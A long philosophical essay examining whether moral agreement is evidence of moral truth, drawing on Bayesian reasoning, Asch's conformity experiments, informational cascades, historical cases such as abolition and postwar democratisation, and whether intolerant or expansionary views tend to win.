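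Condorcet's theorem concerns questions that have correct answers, but it doesn't require full moral realism, so it can still be useful to antirealists. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the correct answers could be facts that a society has constructed, as long as they exist before the vote and don't depend on its result. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, a set of early draft notes, shows what goes wrong without that condition. If morality were whatever we would in fact converge on, anyone who could influence what we converge on could make an act right by getting us all to accept it, which the notes reject as very implausible. A subjectivist who appeals to idealised reflection avoids this problem, because ideal reflection doesn't include threats.

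The value of agreement as evidence can also be worked out with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Say that a moral view has a 0.5 probability of being true before anyone looks at who believes it. If people use a process that tracks truth fairly well, they come to agree on the view with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Once they agree, the probability that it is true is

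(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Now suppose that a ruler picks the view for reasons unrelated to its truth, and the resulting pressure produces agreement with probability 0.5 whether the view is true or false. The same calculation gives 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so an observer learns nothing from the agreement about whether the view is true. If the observer can't tell which process was at work and thinks each equally likely, agreement has a probability of 0.65 if the view is true and 0.35 if it is false, so seeing agreement raises the view's probability to 0.65.

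Suppose next that two societies agree. If each used the tracking process independently, the odds in favour of the view are 4 × 4 to 1, and its probability rises to about 0.94. If the first society used the tracking process and then forced its conclusion on the second, the probability stays at 0.8, because the second society's agreement is not further evidence. Pressure can therefore spread true views, but its results are only as reliable as the beliefs of whoever applies it, whether it succeeds with ten people or a billion.

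Pressure might even count against a view, if people with good arguments need it less. Suppose rulers enforce agreement on a view with probability 0.3 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false. If the view initially had a 0.5 probability of being true, learning that rulers enforce it lowers that probability to about 0.33. But reformers often face opponents who profit from the existing arrangement and won't listen, so the need for force is not a reliable sign of bad arguments.

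### Conformity in the laboratory

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the psychologist Solomon Asch describes an experiment on how readily people go along with a majority that is plainly wrong. He put seven to nine male students in a classroom and had them say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one of them were working for him. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the others gave the same wrong answer, and the real subject, who sat near the end, answered after hearing nearly all of them. Across 123 subjects, 36.8% of the answers on those rounds followed the majority, whereas people who judge such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time.

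About a quarter of subjects never gave in. According to the British Psychological Society's *The line between conformity and resistance*, more than four in ten gave in at least four times, and almost 11% did so ten times or more.

Asch then varied the size of the majority. Subjects facing one opponent erred 3.6% of the time, those facing two erred 13.6% of the time, and those facing three erred 31.8% of the time. Fifteen opponents produced 31.2%, no more than three did. If subjects had been treating each answer as independent evidence, fifteen people should have swayed them more than three. (Many did suspect the others of following the first speaker like sheep, but they still went along.)

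In Asch's line-judgment experiments, subjects made only a quarter as many errors when one other person answered correctly as when everyone else gave the same wrong answer. More surprisingly, errors also fell, to 9%, when the dissenter chose a line even further from the correct length than the majority's choice. A consensus can therefore look solid mainly because nobody has openly disagreed yet.

Some subjects who gave in had decided that they must be wrong and the group right. Others said they hadn't wanted to spoil the results, and some thought their disagreement revealed a defect they had to hide. All of them underestimated how often they had conformed. So we can't find out whether people hold a view because of pressure simply by asking them.

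A better method is to reduce the pressure and see whether people still agree. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) reports a variation in which the majority still spoke aloud but the subject arrived "late" and wrote his answers down. Errors fell to 12.5%, about a third of the rate when subjects answered aloud, so most of the apparent agreement disappeared. There were only 14 subjects, and the condition wasn't fully private, because all but one assumed that the experimenter would compare their written answers with the majority's.

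In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment at the University of Bern and extended it to politics. They recruited 210 people, 202 of whom gave usable results, and seated each with five actors. The actors gave wrong answers on six of ten line-matching tasks. Subjects paid only a flat fee followed the actors 33% of the time, compared with 25% for those who also earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. The reward was too small to show whether people would still conform when a great deal was at stake.

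Higher stakes may not reduce conformity on difficult questions. In a 1996 experiment with 90 people, which Franzen and Mader review, Robert Baron and colleagues offered some subjects a chance to win $20 for accuracy. The offer roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. Perhaps people who badly want the right answer look to others when they can't see it for themselves. If so, people who care a lot about morality may be more likely to follow the crowd on hard moral questions, though the experiment was small.

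In the political part of the Bern experiment, each subject answered five yes-or-no questions after hearing the actors answer them. Franzen and Mader had randomly assigned the actors one of two opposite sets of answers.

| Should this group have more power or freedom in Switzerland? | "Yes" when the actors said yes | "Yes" when the actors said no |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government | 27% | 3% |
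| Trade unions | 72% | 29% |
| The employers' association | 44% | 6% |
| Citizens | 81% | 33% |
| Companies | 46% | 8% |

The average gap was 38 percentage points, so more than a third of the answers seem to have depended on what five strangers had just said. The subjects were mostly students, and many may never have thought much about the employers' association. People might resist for longer on questions central to their identity, such as religion or abortion, though a 1955 experiment by Richard Crutchfield gives some reason to doubt this. In it, 19% of people judging alone agreed that society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of those who thought the rest of their group agreed. He tested only 90 people, but they answered anonymously, so they had little to fear from disagreeing.

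In all these experiments, it is hard to separate what people believe from what they are willing to say. *The effects of social feedback on private opinions* makes this criticism of Asch's work, citing the reasons his subjects gave for yielding. It is also hard to separate the effect of pressure from that of argument. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, had 58 people give their opinions on a local political issue. Of those who then read information against their own position, 8% changed their minds, compared with 38% of those who instead discussed the issue with a group for 30 to 45 minutes. The discussion may have exposed them to better arguments, or they may simply have disliked being outnumbered. Outside the laboratory, people usually meet moral arguments and social pressure together, so it is just as hard to tell which changed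 their minds.

### Cascades and hidden opinions

People can follow each other into a mistake even when nobody pressures them. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described one way this happens and called it an informational cascade.

Suppose 101 people decide, one after another, whether some practice is wrong. Each has a private clue that points to the right answer 60% of the time. They can see earlier decisions but not other people's clues. The first person follows her clue. If the second person's clue points the same way, he agrees with her. If it doesn't, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume he follows his own clue. Once one answer is two votes ahead, the next person should choose it even if her clue points the other way, because two clues outweigh one. Others then can't infer her clue from her choice, so everyone after her is in the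 same position.

The group settles on the right answer with probability 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or about 69%. The same people voting in secret would be right 98% of the time. In just over half of cases, the first two people determine the outcome for everybody. Nobody has been foolish or cowardly, but the consensus is not much more reliable than one person's opinion.

The problem goes away if people announce their clues as well as their conclusions, because the last person can then weigh all 101 clues. The same distinction matters for OscarD's suggestion that future people might defer to an annual survey of everyone's moral opinions. The survey pools a lot of independent evidence if people report their own intuitions, but it mostly repeats last year's results if they report the views they hold after deferring to last year's survey.

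In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. Suppose a hundred people all privately reject a custom. One will speak out whatever happens, a second will join once one person has spoken, a third once two have, and so on. The first objector sets off the second, the second sets off the third, and soon everyone is objecting. Now suppose the second person is slightly more timid and waits for two others to speak. The first objector speaks, nobody joins him, and the other 99 go on publicly supporting a custom that none of them wants. The two groups have the same private opinions and almost the same courage, but an observer would think that the first group unanimously opposed the custom and that the second almost unanimously supported it.

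Kuran used this to explain why the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the people who brought it about. He also argued that hidden opinions can eventually disappear, because people who conceal a view can't pass on the reasons for it, and their children hear only the other side. Agreement that began as pretence can then become sincere without anyone having answered the objections to it.

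### Telling the two apart

Outsiders can't directly observe why people agree, but they can look for signs, such as independent starting points. If people with different traditions and little contact reach the same view, they probably didn't copy it from one another. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, a set of draft notes, similarly distinguishes societies that agree because of shared but independent factors from societies that influenced each other.

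If societies arrive at the same values independently, they didn't copy each other, but something other than the truth may have led them to agree. The notes describe a "power convergence hypothesis", on which many civilisations end up with values that serve something unrelated to what is good, such as economic power or population size. For example, two societies that had never met might both come to honour hard work because the alternatives left them poor.

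Another sign is freedom to dissent. Silence suggests that people have few objections if they can object safely, but it suggests very little if they could lose their jobs for objecting. A belief that goes against people's interests is also some evidence of agreement through reasons, since self-interest can't explain it. Pressure still can, though, and many people have died for false religions. Finally, one can wait for the pressure to end and see whether the agreement lasts. But as Kuran's point about children implies, a view may survive only because everyone who knew the arguments against it has died.

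Forethought's historical examples of agreement under pressure include the abolition of slavery in many countries, the Mormon Church's abandonment of polygamy, and the embrace of democracy in Germany and Japan after the Second World War. These three cases are quite different.

#### Slavery

Many countries stopped trading and owning slaves because Britain pressed them to. In 1850, for instance, British warships attacked slave ships in Brazilian waters and ports, and Brazil outlawed the trade within months. Counting each country that abolished slavery as an independent judge would therefore overestimate how much evidence their agreement provides that slavery is wrong.

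But the British had reached their own view under much less pressure. Slave traders and planters were rich, had friends in Parliament and could argue their case freely, but they still lost. Opposition to slavery also had several sources. Quakers objected on religious grounds, French revolutionaries appealed to the rights of man, and the enslaved people of Haiti freed themselves by revolt.

It is less clear whether the British acted against their interests. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that they turned against slavery once their sugar colonies were in decline. But the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years. If that is even roughly right, self-interest poorly explains why the campaign lasted so long.

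The agreement also outlasted British naval supremacy. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union later forced millions to work, but the legal ownership of people has not returned as an accepted institution anywhere. This is only moderate evidence, because a government that restored legal slavery today would face pressure from nearly every other government.

Pressure had also protected slavery itself. From 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives refused to discuss petitions against it. Slaveholders punished enslaved people who complained, although nobody knew better what slavery was like. The accounts published by former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Frederick Douglass gave readers evidence that had been missing from the earlier consensus. This evidence is perhaps the best reason in the history of abolition to think that the change of opinion was a response to something real.

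#### Polygamy

In the nineteenth century, the US federal government set out to end polygamy, then a defining religious practice of the Mormon Church. An 1887 act dissolved the Church as a legal corporation and let the government seize much of its property. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, "conveniently experienced divine revelation", as Forethought puts it, that plural marriage should stop. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

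The Church's change of mind fails every test of agreement through reasons that was available at the time. Its leaders didn't reach their conclusion independently of the government, they couldn't safely reach a different one, and accepting it was plainly in their interest. Some members kept marrying in secret for years.

Mormons' present disapproval of plural marriage looks more like a sincere belief, and it has lasted for over a century. But the Church began excommunicating members who entered new plural marriages, and some of those who kept the practice formed their own groups. Part of the agreement among Mormons therefore comes from a change in who belongs to the Church. Most other members grew up with the new teaching. The survival test is of little use in a case like this, and bigamy is still illegal anyway.

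The government may still have been right about polygamy. One could object to the practice because of how it affected women and young men, and that objection would be just as strong if nobody had ever threatened the Church. Because Mormons agreed under pressure, their agreement adds almost no support to the objection.

#### Democracy in Germany and Japan

In Germany and Japan the pressure was a military occupation. American officials drafted Japan's constitution in about a week in February 1946. Surveys in the American zone of Germany in the late 1940s found that about half the population thought National Socialism had been a good idea badly carried out. When the political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba asked people in 1959 what made them proud of their country, only 7% of West Germans mentioned their political institutions, compared with 85% of Americans.

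West Germans grew more attached to democracy after the occupation ended. By the late 1970s, about 30% mentioned their political institutions when asked the same question. Japan regained its sovereignty in 1952 and did not amend its constitution for at least the next seventy years, although the constitution is hard to amend and American troops never entirely left.

East Germany began with the same culture and recent history as West Germany, but its Soviet occupiers imposed a different system. Official results regularly gave the government's candidates about 99% of the vote. When it became clear in 1989 that Soviet troops wouldn't intervene, the system collapsed within months, and the former ruling party won about 16% in the free election of March 1990. Force had produced public agreement in both German states, but the agreement survived without force only in the West.

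This suggests that West Germans found something in democracy that they wanted to keep. It doesn't follow that they discovered a moral truth, because their economy boomed in the 1950s and they might have grown fond of any tolerable government that came with the boom. Both countries had also tried parliamentary politics before their dictatorships, so the occupiers had something to build on.

### Whether the spread of liberal values supports them

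Abolition and democracy are parts of a much larger change. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) argues that values have become more liberal throughout human history, and that the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct. He is replying to "debunking" sceptics, who say that our moral beliefs come from emotions that our genes and culture have instilled in us. If they are right, we probably don't know the objective moral facts even if there are any. Huemer answers that genes and culture might explain a particular society's values, but they don't explain why so many societies have moved in the same direction.

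The best-known debunking argument is Sharon Street's "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). Street starts by claiming that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For example, people who thought they ought to look after their children left more descendants than people who didn't. She then asks realists how selection relates to the moral truths they believe in. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence for selection to have led us anywhere near those truths. If there is a relation, realists have to say that our ancestors survived because they perceived moral truths. Street thinks this is a worse scientific explanation than the simpler one that certain attitudes made people behave in ways that helped them reproduce, whether or not the attitudes were true. Shafer-Landau notes in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*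 that Street's argument also targets realism about other kinds of value.

On Street's account, natural selection is like the ruler in the Bayesian example, who picks a view for reasons unrelated to its truth. Even if all humans agreed that parents should care for their children, a realist would learn nothing from their agreement. Antirealists avoid the dilemma because they don't think there are independent moral truths that our attitudes could fail to match.

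Huemer replies, fairly convincingly, that the recent liberal trend has been too fast for genetic change to explain, and that much of it runs against tendencies selection probably favoured, such as preferring one's own group. But selection could still have supplied the intuitions people started from. Someone who thinks her own suffering matters, and can find no relevant difference between herself and a foreigner, may conclude that the foreigner's suffering matters too. People everywhere could follow this reasoning and converge because they share an evolved starting point, just as people who share misleading evidence can all reach the same false conclusion. The trend would then show that people had become more consistent, which an antirealist can welcome, but not that their starting point was correct.

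Forethought lists three other explanations for the trend. It might be a single wave of change that could easily have gone differently. If the industrial revolution had happened in China, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union the Cold War, they might be much more authoritarian. The trend might also have arisen because liberal societies tend to do better in industrial economies. Or globalisation might have given everyone a stronger incentive to conform, because countries that share values find it easier to trade and to avoid war. If any of these explanations is right, the past trend gives us no reason to expect further moral progress.

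These explanations weaken Huemer's argument to different degrees. If there was only one wave, it counts as one event, and the number of countries it reached is no better evidence than the number of judges who copy a leader. On the economic explanation, many societies could have changed independently, but they were responding to economic growth rather than moral truth. Globalisation is a form of pressure. A realist could accept part of each explanation and still say that moral truth contributed. It is hard to see how anyone could measure that contribution, because liberal countries were also rich, powerful and in contact with everyone else.

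The best evidence would come from societies that became liberal without wealth, conquest or contact, but there are few clear examples. The World Values Survey offers limited evidence. Neighbouring societies grew more alike while the world as a whole grew more divided, which fits influence between neighbours, or similar local conditions, better than it fits many societies independently discovering the same truth. But the survey covers only about forty years, and Huemer's argument concerns a much longer history.

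Hopster replies to Huemer in *Explaining historical moral convergence*. He accepts that there seems to have been a global shift towards liberal values, but argues that realism fits the historical data less well than Huemer suggests and that antirealism explains the data better.

Calling the trend progress also risks being circular. As Forethought points out, we are products of whatever process led to modern Western values, so it is no surprise that we prefer them to earlier ones. If the process had led to different values, the people who held them would have looked back and seen progress too.

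The random walk from the discussion of reflection illustrates this. Imagine a society whose values move one unit in a random direction in each period. After 10,000 periods, its historians measure how far each earlier age was from their current values. On average, they find that the society was about 100 units away at the start, 50 units away with 2,500 periods left, and 10 units away with 100 left. They conclude that their ancestors were steadily approaching the truth, but they would have concluded the same wherever the random changes had led.

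So the feeling that the past was morally worse is hardly any evidence that values have improved. But Huemer's argument doesn't rest entirely on that feeling. Societies drifting independently would move in different directions, so we still need to explain why many moved the same way. We can describe this movement without praising it, by counting how many countries hold elections or permit torture. The circularity affects the next step, when we call that direction the right one.

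To avoid circular reasoning, people could ask whether earlier generations were wrong by their own standards. Some defenders of slavery claimed that enslaved people were content, and those who sincerely believed this would have had to reconsider when they learned the facts. This test works well where a moral view depended on a factual mistake or an inconsistency, but it can't settle a disagreement between people who knew the same facts and cared about different things.

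One can also look for moral losses, though Forethought observes that these are hard to notice from within, because pointing them out usually means defending a view that is now unpopular or taboo. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, might regret the shift to small families. If the US fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman, the country would now have over a billion people, most of whom would presumably be glad to exist. Another possible loss is the rise of factory farming, which did not exist in 1900. People now kill about 200 million chickens a day. Few people mention either change when they describe progress.

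Even if past moral progress was real, what caused it may not work for the moral questions that remain. Women, workers and racial minorities changed people's minds partly by protesting, striking and arguing on their own behalf. Forethought notes that chickens can't do this, and neither can people who will never exist unless others decide to create them. Engineers could design digital minds that never complain and sincerely enjoy serving us, even if there is something wrong with keeping them as servants. A society could therefore remove every penalty for dissent and still not hear from any of these groups.

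## Whether intolerant moral views are more likely to win

A moral view can spread because of what it tells its followers to do, however good or bad the reasons for believing it. If it tells them to convert their neighbours and give up every rival, it may gain ground on views that demand neither. At the symposium, Tremlett wondered whether this explains why so many people now follow Christianity or Islam, and whether moral and political views might spread in the same way. He was thinking of religions that are exclusive, meaning that followers may not hold another, and expansionary, meaning that followers should bring other people in. (He added that plenty of Christians and Muslims don't fit the description.) He was asking, not asserting, but his worry amounts to this argument:

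1. Exclusive and expansionary views outcompete tolerant ones.
2. Exclusive and expansionary views tend to be mistaken, or closed to correction.
3. So a world that has converged on one moral view has probably converged on a bad one.

A slight competitive advantage isn't enough to conclude that an intolerant view would probably win. Suppose that one of ten competing views will become universal, and that the only intolerant one is five times as likely to do so as each of the others. Its chance of winning is then only about 36% (5 in 14). It would have to be more than nine times as likely to win as each rival to have a better than even chance.

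### The ideological urn

Tremlett also put the worry in terms of an image from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing things to pulling balls out of a giant urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that anybody could make a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

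For his main hypothesis, Bostrom sets the threshold for destruction at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Tremlett's description of black balls as technologies that can cause extinction therefore isn't quite right. A technology that could destroy civilisation also isn't necessarily a black ball. Bostrom counts real nuclear weapons as a grey ball because the material for them is so hard to produce.

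Bostrom uses "technology" broadly enough to include ideologies, so an ideology could be a black ball in his sense if it led to ruin on that scale. Tremlett instead used the term for an ideology that forces out all the others, whether or not it destroys anybody. You can keep every white ball you draw until you draw a black one, and then you have to throw the white ones away. Even if there are few black balls in the bag, he said, you would always end up holding one.

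The arithmetic supports him if nobody can ever get rid of a black ball. Suppose that in each period an intolerant view has a 1% chance of taking over permanently. The chance that this happens within n periods is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% after 100 periods and 99% after 500. Making black balls rarer only delays the takeover. At 0.01% per period, the chance reaches 63% after 10,000 periods.

Now suppose that takeovers can end. If an intolerant view takes over with probability a in each tolerant period and loses its dominance with probability b in each intolerant period, then in the long run intolerant views dominate a/(a + b) of the time. If a is 1% and b is 4%, tolerant spells last 100 periods on average and intolerant ones last 25, so intolerant views dominate 20% of the time.

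| Chance per period that dominance ends | Average length of dominance | Chance that an intolerant view is dominant after 100 periods | After 500 periods | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Permanent | 63% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 periods | 61% | 91% | 91% |
| 1% | 100 periods | 43% | 50% | 50% |
| 4% | 25 periods | 20% | 20% | 20% |

So the conclusion depends on how reversible takeovers are, and we may not learn this from experience until late. After 100 periods, a world where dominance is permanent looks almost the same as one where it lasts 1,000 periods. Past experience could also mislead us if something new, such as institutions enforced by AGI, made takeovers much harder to reverse.

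Bostrom's urn lends less support to the permanence of ideologies than it seems to. He says that we can invent but can't un-invent, and it's true that nobody can make the world forget Nazism. But people can stop believing an ideology they still know about, as Germans did with Nazism. On the other hand, Bostrom thinks a world with a technological black ball might need constant surveillance of everybody and far stronger global governance, and both would be very useful to an intolerant regime that wanted to stay in power.

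The urn also leaves out ways for tolerant people to win. They might learn to recognise dangerous ideologies. If that halved the 1% risk of an intolerant takeover every period, the chance of one ever happening would be only about 2%. A tolerant order might also become permanent. If that had a 3% chance each period, against 1% for an intolerant takeover, it would happen first three times out of four. Tremlett's rule also doesn't settle what happens when someone draws two black balls. Each forbids the other, but it might be that neither side is strong enough to win.

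### The evidence from religion

Christianity and Islam both officially forbid their followers to hold another religion. Neither existed two thousand years ago, but by 2020 more than half the world's people belonged to one of them. According to Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025), 28.8% of people were Christians in 2020 and 25.6% were Muslims. Another 24.2% had no religion, 14.9% were Hindus, 4.1% were Buddhists, about 0.2% were Jews, and 2.2% followed other religions, including folk religions.

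But it isn't clear that the world is still converging. Over the decade, the Christian share fell by 1.8 percentage points and the Muslim share rose by the same amount, so their combined share stayed at 54.4%. On Pew's figures, the chance that two people picked at random fall into the same category was about 23% in both years. That figure overstates how united people are, because Pew counts Catholics, Protestants and Orthodox Christians as one group. Hinduism, which mostly doesn't seek converts or require exclusive loyalty, held steady with 1.2 billion followers.

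#### How Christianity grew

Christianity is the best case for the power of exclusivity, because it grew for nearly three centuries before any Roman emperor adopted it. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996) that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and about 6 million in 300. That sounds as if it required miracles, or at least mass conversions, which is what earlier scholars had assumed, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Stark points out. But the New Testament scholar Bart Ehrman explains in *The Rate of Christian Growth* that it takes growth of only about 40% a decade:

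1,000 × 1.4²⁶ ≈ 6.3 million.

Every hundred Christians had to become 140 within ten years, which they could do by talking to friends and relatives.

Ehrman grants in *How Many Early Christians Were There and When* that a religion can grow this fast, as the Mormon Church did for most of its history, but he thinks Stark's estimate has other problems, including its starting point. In *Playing with the Numbers of Christians*, he begins with about 20 followers soon after Jesus's death and ends with 6 million in 312, which requires growth of 56% a decade. At Stark's 40%, those 20 people would have become only about 260,000. The 6 million is also uncertain, since it comes from a tentative suggestion by some historians that a tenth of the empire was Christian. Nor can the rate have stayed constant for long after 312. *How fast should the church grow?* reports that Stark had Christians becoming a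 majority of the empire's 60 million people by 350. Another twenty years at the same rate would have produced 66 million Christians, more than the empire's population.

None of these estimates explains why people converted. In *The Triumph of Christianity* (2018), Ehrman attributes much of Christianity's growth to its combination of recruiting and exclusivity. A worshipper of Jupiter who took up the cult of Isis went on worshipping Jupiter, but one who became a Christian had to give up all the pagan gods, so every pagan cult lost a worshipper at once. Judaism was exclusive too, but Jews did much less to recruit.

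The Kenyon Review's *Hard and Brittle Religions* (2015) compares the spread of religions in Africa with the spread of languages. English and French have spread across the continent as languages of commerce and medicine, but people still speak the smallest African languages at home. In contrast, the essay claims, some form of Christianity or Islam has completely replaced the smallest African cults. This may be because people can learn a new language without giving up their old one. The essay overstates the loss, since many African Christians and Muslims still honour ancestors or consult traditional healers. Their behaviour suggests that exclusive religions are often less exclusive in practice than in doctrine.

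Conquest is an alternative explanation. It clearly mattered in the Americas, and the emperor Theodosius banned pagan worship in the 390s. But The Kenyon Review notes that the Mongols converted to Islam after conquering much of the Muslim world, and that early Christians were a small sect whose faith put them at a social and political disadvantage.

#### Demands, births and marriages

Modern research suggests that demanding churches attract people for reasons besides exclusivity. In "Why Strict Churches Are Strong" (1994), the economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that strict rules keep half-hearted people away. A congregation in which everyone sings, gives money and visits the sick has more to offer than one in which most people only come for weddings. But a church that demands too much loses people who would have been good members.

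Birth rates may matter more than strictness in determining which religions grow. In 2001, the sociologists Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde studied why conservative Protestant churches in the United States had grown while mainline ones shrank. They estimated that conservative women's larger families and earlier childbearing explained 76% of the trend among people born between 1903 and 1973. Pew Research Center likewise attributes Islam's recent growth mostly to a young population and high fertility, and little of it to conversion. Strictness may still contribute by encouraging large families, but a tolerant religion whose followers had many children could grow in the same way.

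A small, stubborn minority can also get its way without converting anybody. Taleb, in *The Most Intolerant Wins*, claims that an intransigent group of three or four percent can make a whole population submit to its preferences. If one guest at a dinner eats only halal meat and the others don't mind what they eat, the host may serve halal meat to everyone. This changes what the other guests eat without changing their beliefs, and they would probably object if the minority demanded that they give up something they cared about.

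Taleb's religious example does involve a change of faith. A blog post also called *The Most Intolerant Wins* quotes his account of how Egypt's Christians, the Copts, became a minority. Under Islamic law, a man who marries a Muslim woman must convert, a child with one Muslim parent is Muslim, and leaving Islam is punishable by death. Suppose Muslims start as 10% of the population, 2% of Copts in each generation marry Muslims, and all couples have equally many children. The Coptic share after n generations is then 0.9 × 0.98ⁿ, which drops below half after 30 generations, or about 750 years, even if no Copt finds Islam convincing. The model leaves out other pressures, such as the poll tax on non-Muslims. The economic historian Mohamed Saleh has argued that this tax led poorer Copts in particular to convert.

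#### Leaving

In the urn model, a rule against leaving lowers b, the chance that dominance ends. Many people leave their religion when they can do so safely. Pew Research Center compared the childhood and current religions of adults under 55 in 117 countries and territories. It found that 3.1 people had left Christianity for each person who had joined it, and 3.2 had given up religion for each person who had joined one after being raised without any. Between 2010 and 2020, Christians lost their majority in Britain, France, Australia and Uruguay. The share of the world's people without a religion rose from 23.3% to 24.2% over the same decade, even though they are older and have fewer children than Christians, Muslims or Hindus.

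Few people moved into or out of Islam, but surveys can't measure how many would like to leave in countries that punish leaving. Two-thirds of the religiously unaffiliated live in China, whose government officially promotes atheism, so tolerance doesn't fully explain that group's growth.

Looking only at successful religions would also be a mistake, because most exclusive and expansionary religions might fail even if every very successful one had both traits. The Manichaeans sent missionaries from the Roman Empire to China and then died out. The Shakers recruited energetically and demanded total commitment, but they also required celibacy, and hardly any remain. I know of no count of such failures that would let anyone calculate the advantage exclusivity gives.

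Exclusivity plausibly helped Christianity and Islam displace religions whose followers could also worship in other traditions. But there is little historical evidence that one exclusive religion eventually defeats all the others, or that it keeps its followers once they are free to leave.

### Are intolerant views worse?

Even if exclusive and expansionary views tend to win, they aren't necessarily wrong. Abolitionists held that nobody may own slaves, rejected every compromise that would have let slavery continue, and tried to impose their view on the whole world. In a sense, every moral claim is exclusive, since anyone who believes slavery is wrong must deny that it is permissible.

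If a view wins because of its rules about marriage and conversion, its victory is no evidence that it is true, for the same reason that agreement under pressure usually isn't. But winning this way doesn't make it more likely to be false than the views it defeated. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that a single moral error can eliminate most of the future's value, most tolerant views are probably badly mistaken too. A better reason to fear an intolerant winner is that it might keep its followers from hearing objections, while people who held a mistaken tolerant view could discover the mistake and change their minds.

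*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives reasons to take this seriously. It defines fanaticism by three traits: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. Fanatics see doubt as evil, so they resist further reflection and try to lock in their existing values. The essay finds that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and that fanatical actors account for 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period. These classifications involve a lot of judgement, as the essay acknowledges, and the link with violence is partly a result of including willingness to use violence in the definition.

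However, a view can be exclusive and expansionary without being fanatical. The essay contrasts fanatics with Martin Luther King, who had radical moral convictions and worked hard to spread them, but listened to evidence, built coalitions and opposed violence. Someone can also hold terrible views without being a fanatic. A hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi", for example, would lack certainty and so might be argued out of his views.

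#### Why fanatics often lose

The traits that close a movement to correction can also weaken it. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, fanatics today control only a small fraction of the world's economy, reason badly, and struggle to form broad alliances. But they also have devoted followers, a readiness to do what others won't, and a history of surviving and even thriving during upheavals. The essay leaves open whether these advantages will outweigh the disadvantages, and suggests that neither fanatics nor their opponents may ever win completely.

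Exclusive movements also tend to split, because if only one view is permissible, followers can't live with even small disagreements about what that view is. Stalin had Trotskyists executed, and ISIS murdered other Muslims for being insufficiently pious. After the Reformation, Catholics and Protestants fought for more than a century without either side eliminating the other, and many rulers accepted some toleration out of exhaustion. In the urn model, a black ball may therefore split into rival views soon after someone draws it.

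Tolerant societies can also defend themselves and spread. Liberal democracies helped to defeat Nazi Germany, though they needed the help of Stalin's Soviet Union, which was itself intolerant. The democracies then rebuilt western Germany as a liberal democracy. This complicates Tremlett's contrast, since a society willing to fight for toleration and spread it abroad is also expansionary.

#### Refusing to tolerate coercion

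Such a society needn't be intolerant in the way that worried Tremlett. It can stop people from forcing their beliefs on others without punishing anyone for holding or arguing for a rival belief. A country can prevent forced conversions, for example, and still let missionaries preach in public. Its citizens will then hear objections to the country's principles and can act on them.

The line between stopping violence and punishing belief is hard to maintain in practice. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that a tolerant society may suppress intolerant movements if their members answer arguments with fists or pistols, but that doing so is most unwise while argument and public opinion can keep them in check. West Germany's constitutional court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. The Communists had won only 2.2% of the vote in the previous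 election, so they probably posed little danger. A state that bans parties for what they might do in power has started to punish people for their beliefs.

Commenters on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* debated whether liberal societies deserve this much trust. An Indonesian doctoral student in sociology pointed out that Western governments encouraged and helped the anti-communist killings of 1965–66 in Indonesia, in which between 500,000 and a million people died, while presenting liberal democracy as a path to freedom for everyone. The student argued that confident, apparently reasonable people with a universal creed can be dangerous too. A co-author of the essay replied that fanatical anti-communism drove the killings, in violation of liberal principles. Another commenter compared this reply to a communist's claim that Stalin's crimes weren't real communism, and added that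 the Nazis had risen to power in a fairly liberal society by exploiting its freedom of speech.

The best answer given is that liberal democracies can find and correct their mistakes through elections, independent courts and a free press. American officials had to hide much of what they did abroad, and the government later released documents that exposed it. I find this persuasive as a comparison with one-party states, which lack these safeguards by design. But the correction came decades after the deaths in Indonesia, and the Weimar Republic's courts and elections didn't prevent its collapse. Tolerant institutions probably lower the chance of a takeover and raise the chance of recovery, the two probabilities that matter in the urn model, but nobody knows by how much.

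### Patient views and catchy ones

Intolerance is one trait that could help a view spread regardless of its merits, and Forethought suggests that patience is another. Impartial altruists care about people in the distant future, so they have more reason to save. Suppose that investments return 5% a year. If altruists reinvest everything and everyone else spends two-fifths of the return, the altruists' wealth grows by 5% a year and everyone else's by 3%. Altruists who start with 1% of the world's wealth would then own half of it after about 240 years and 99% after 500, without persuading or coercing anyone. They might also choose to have more children.

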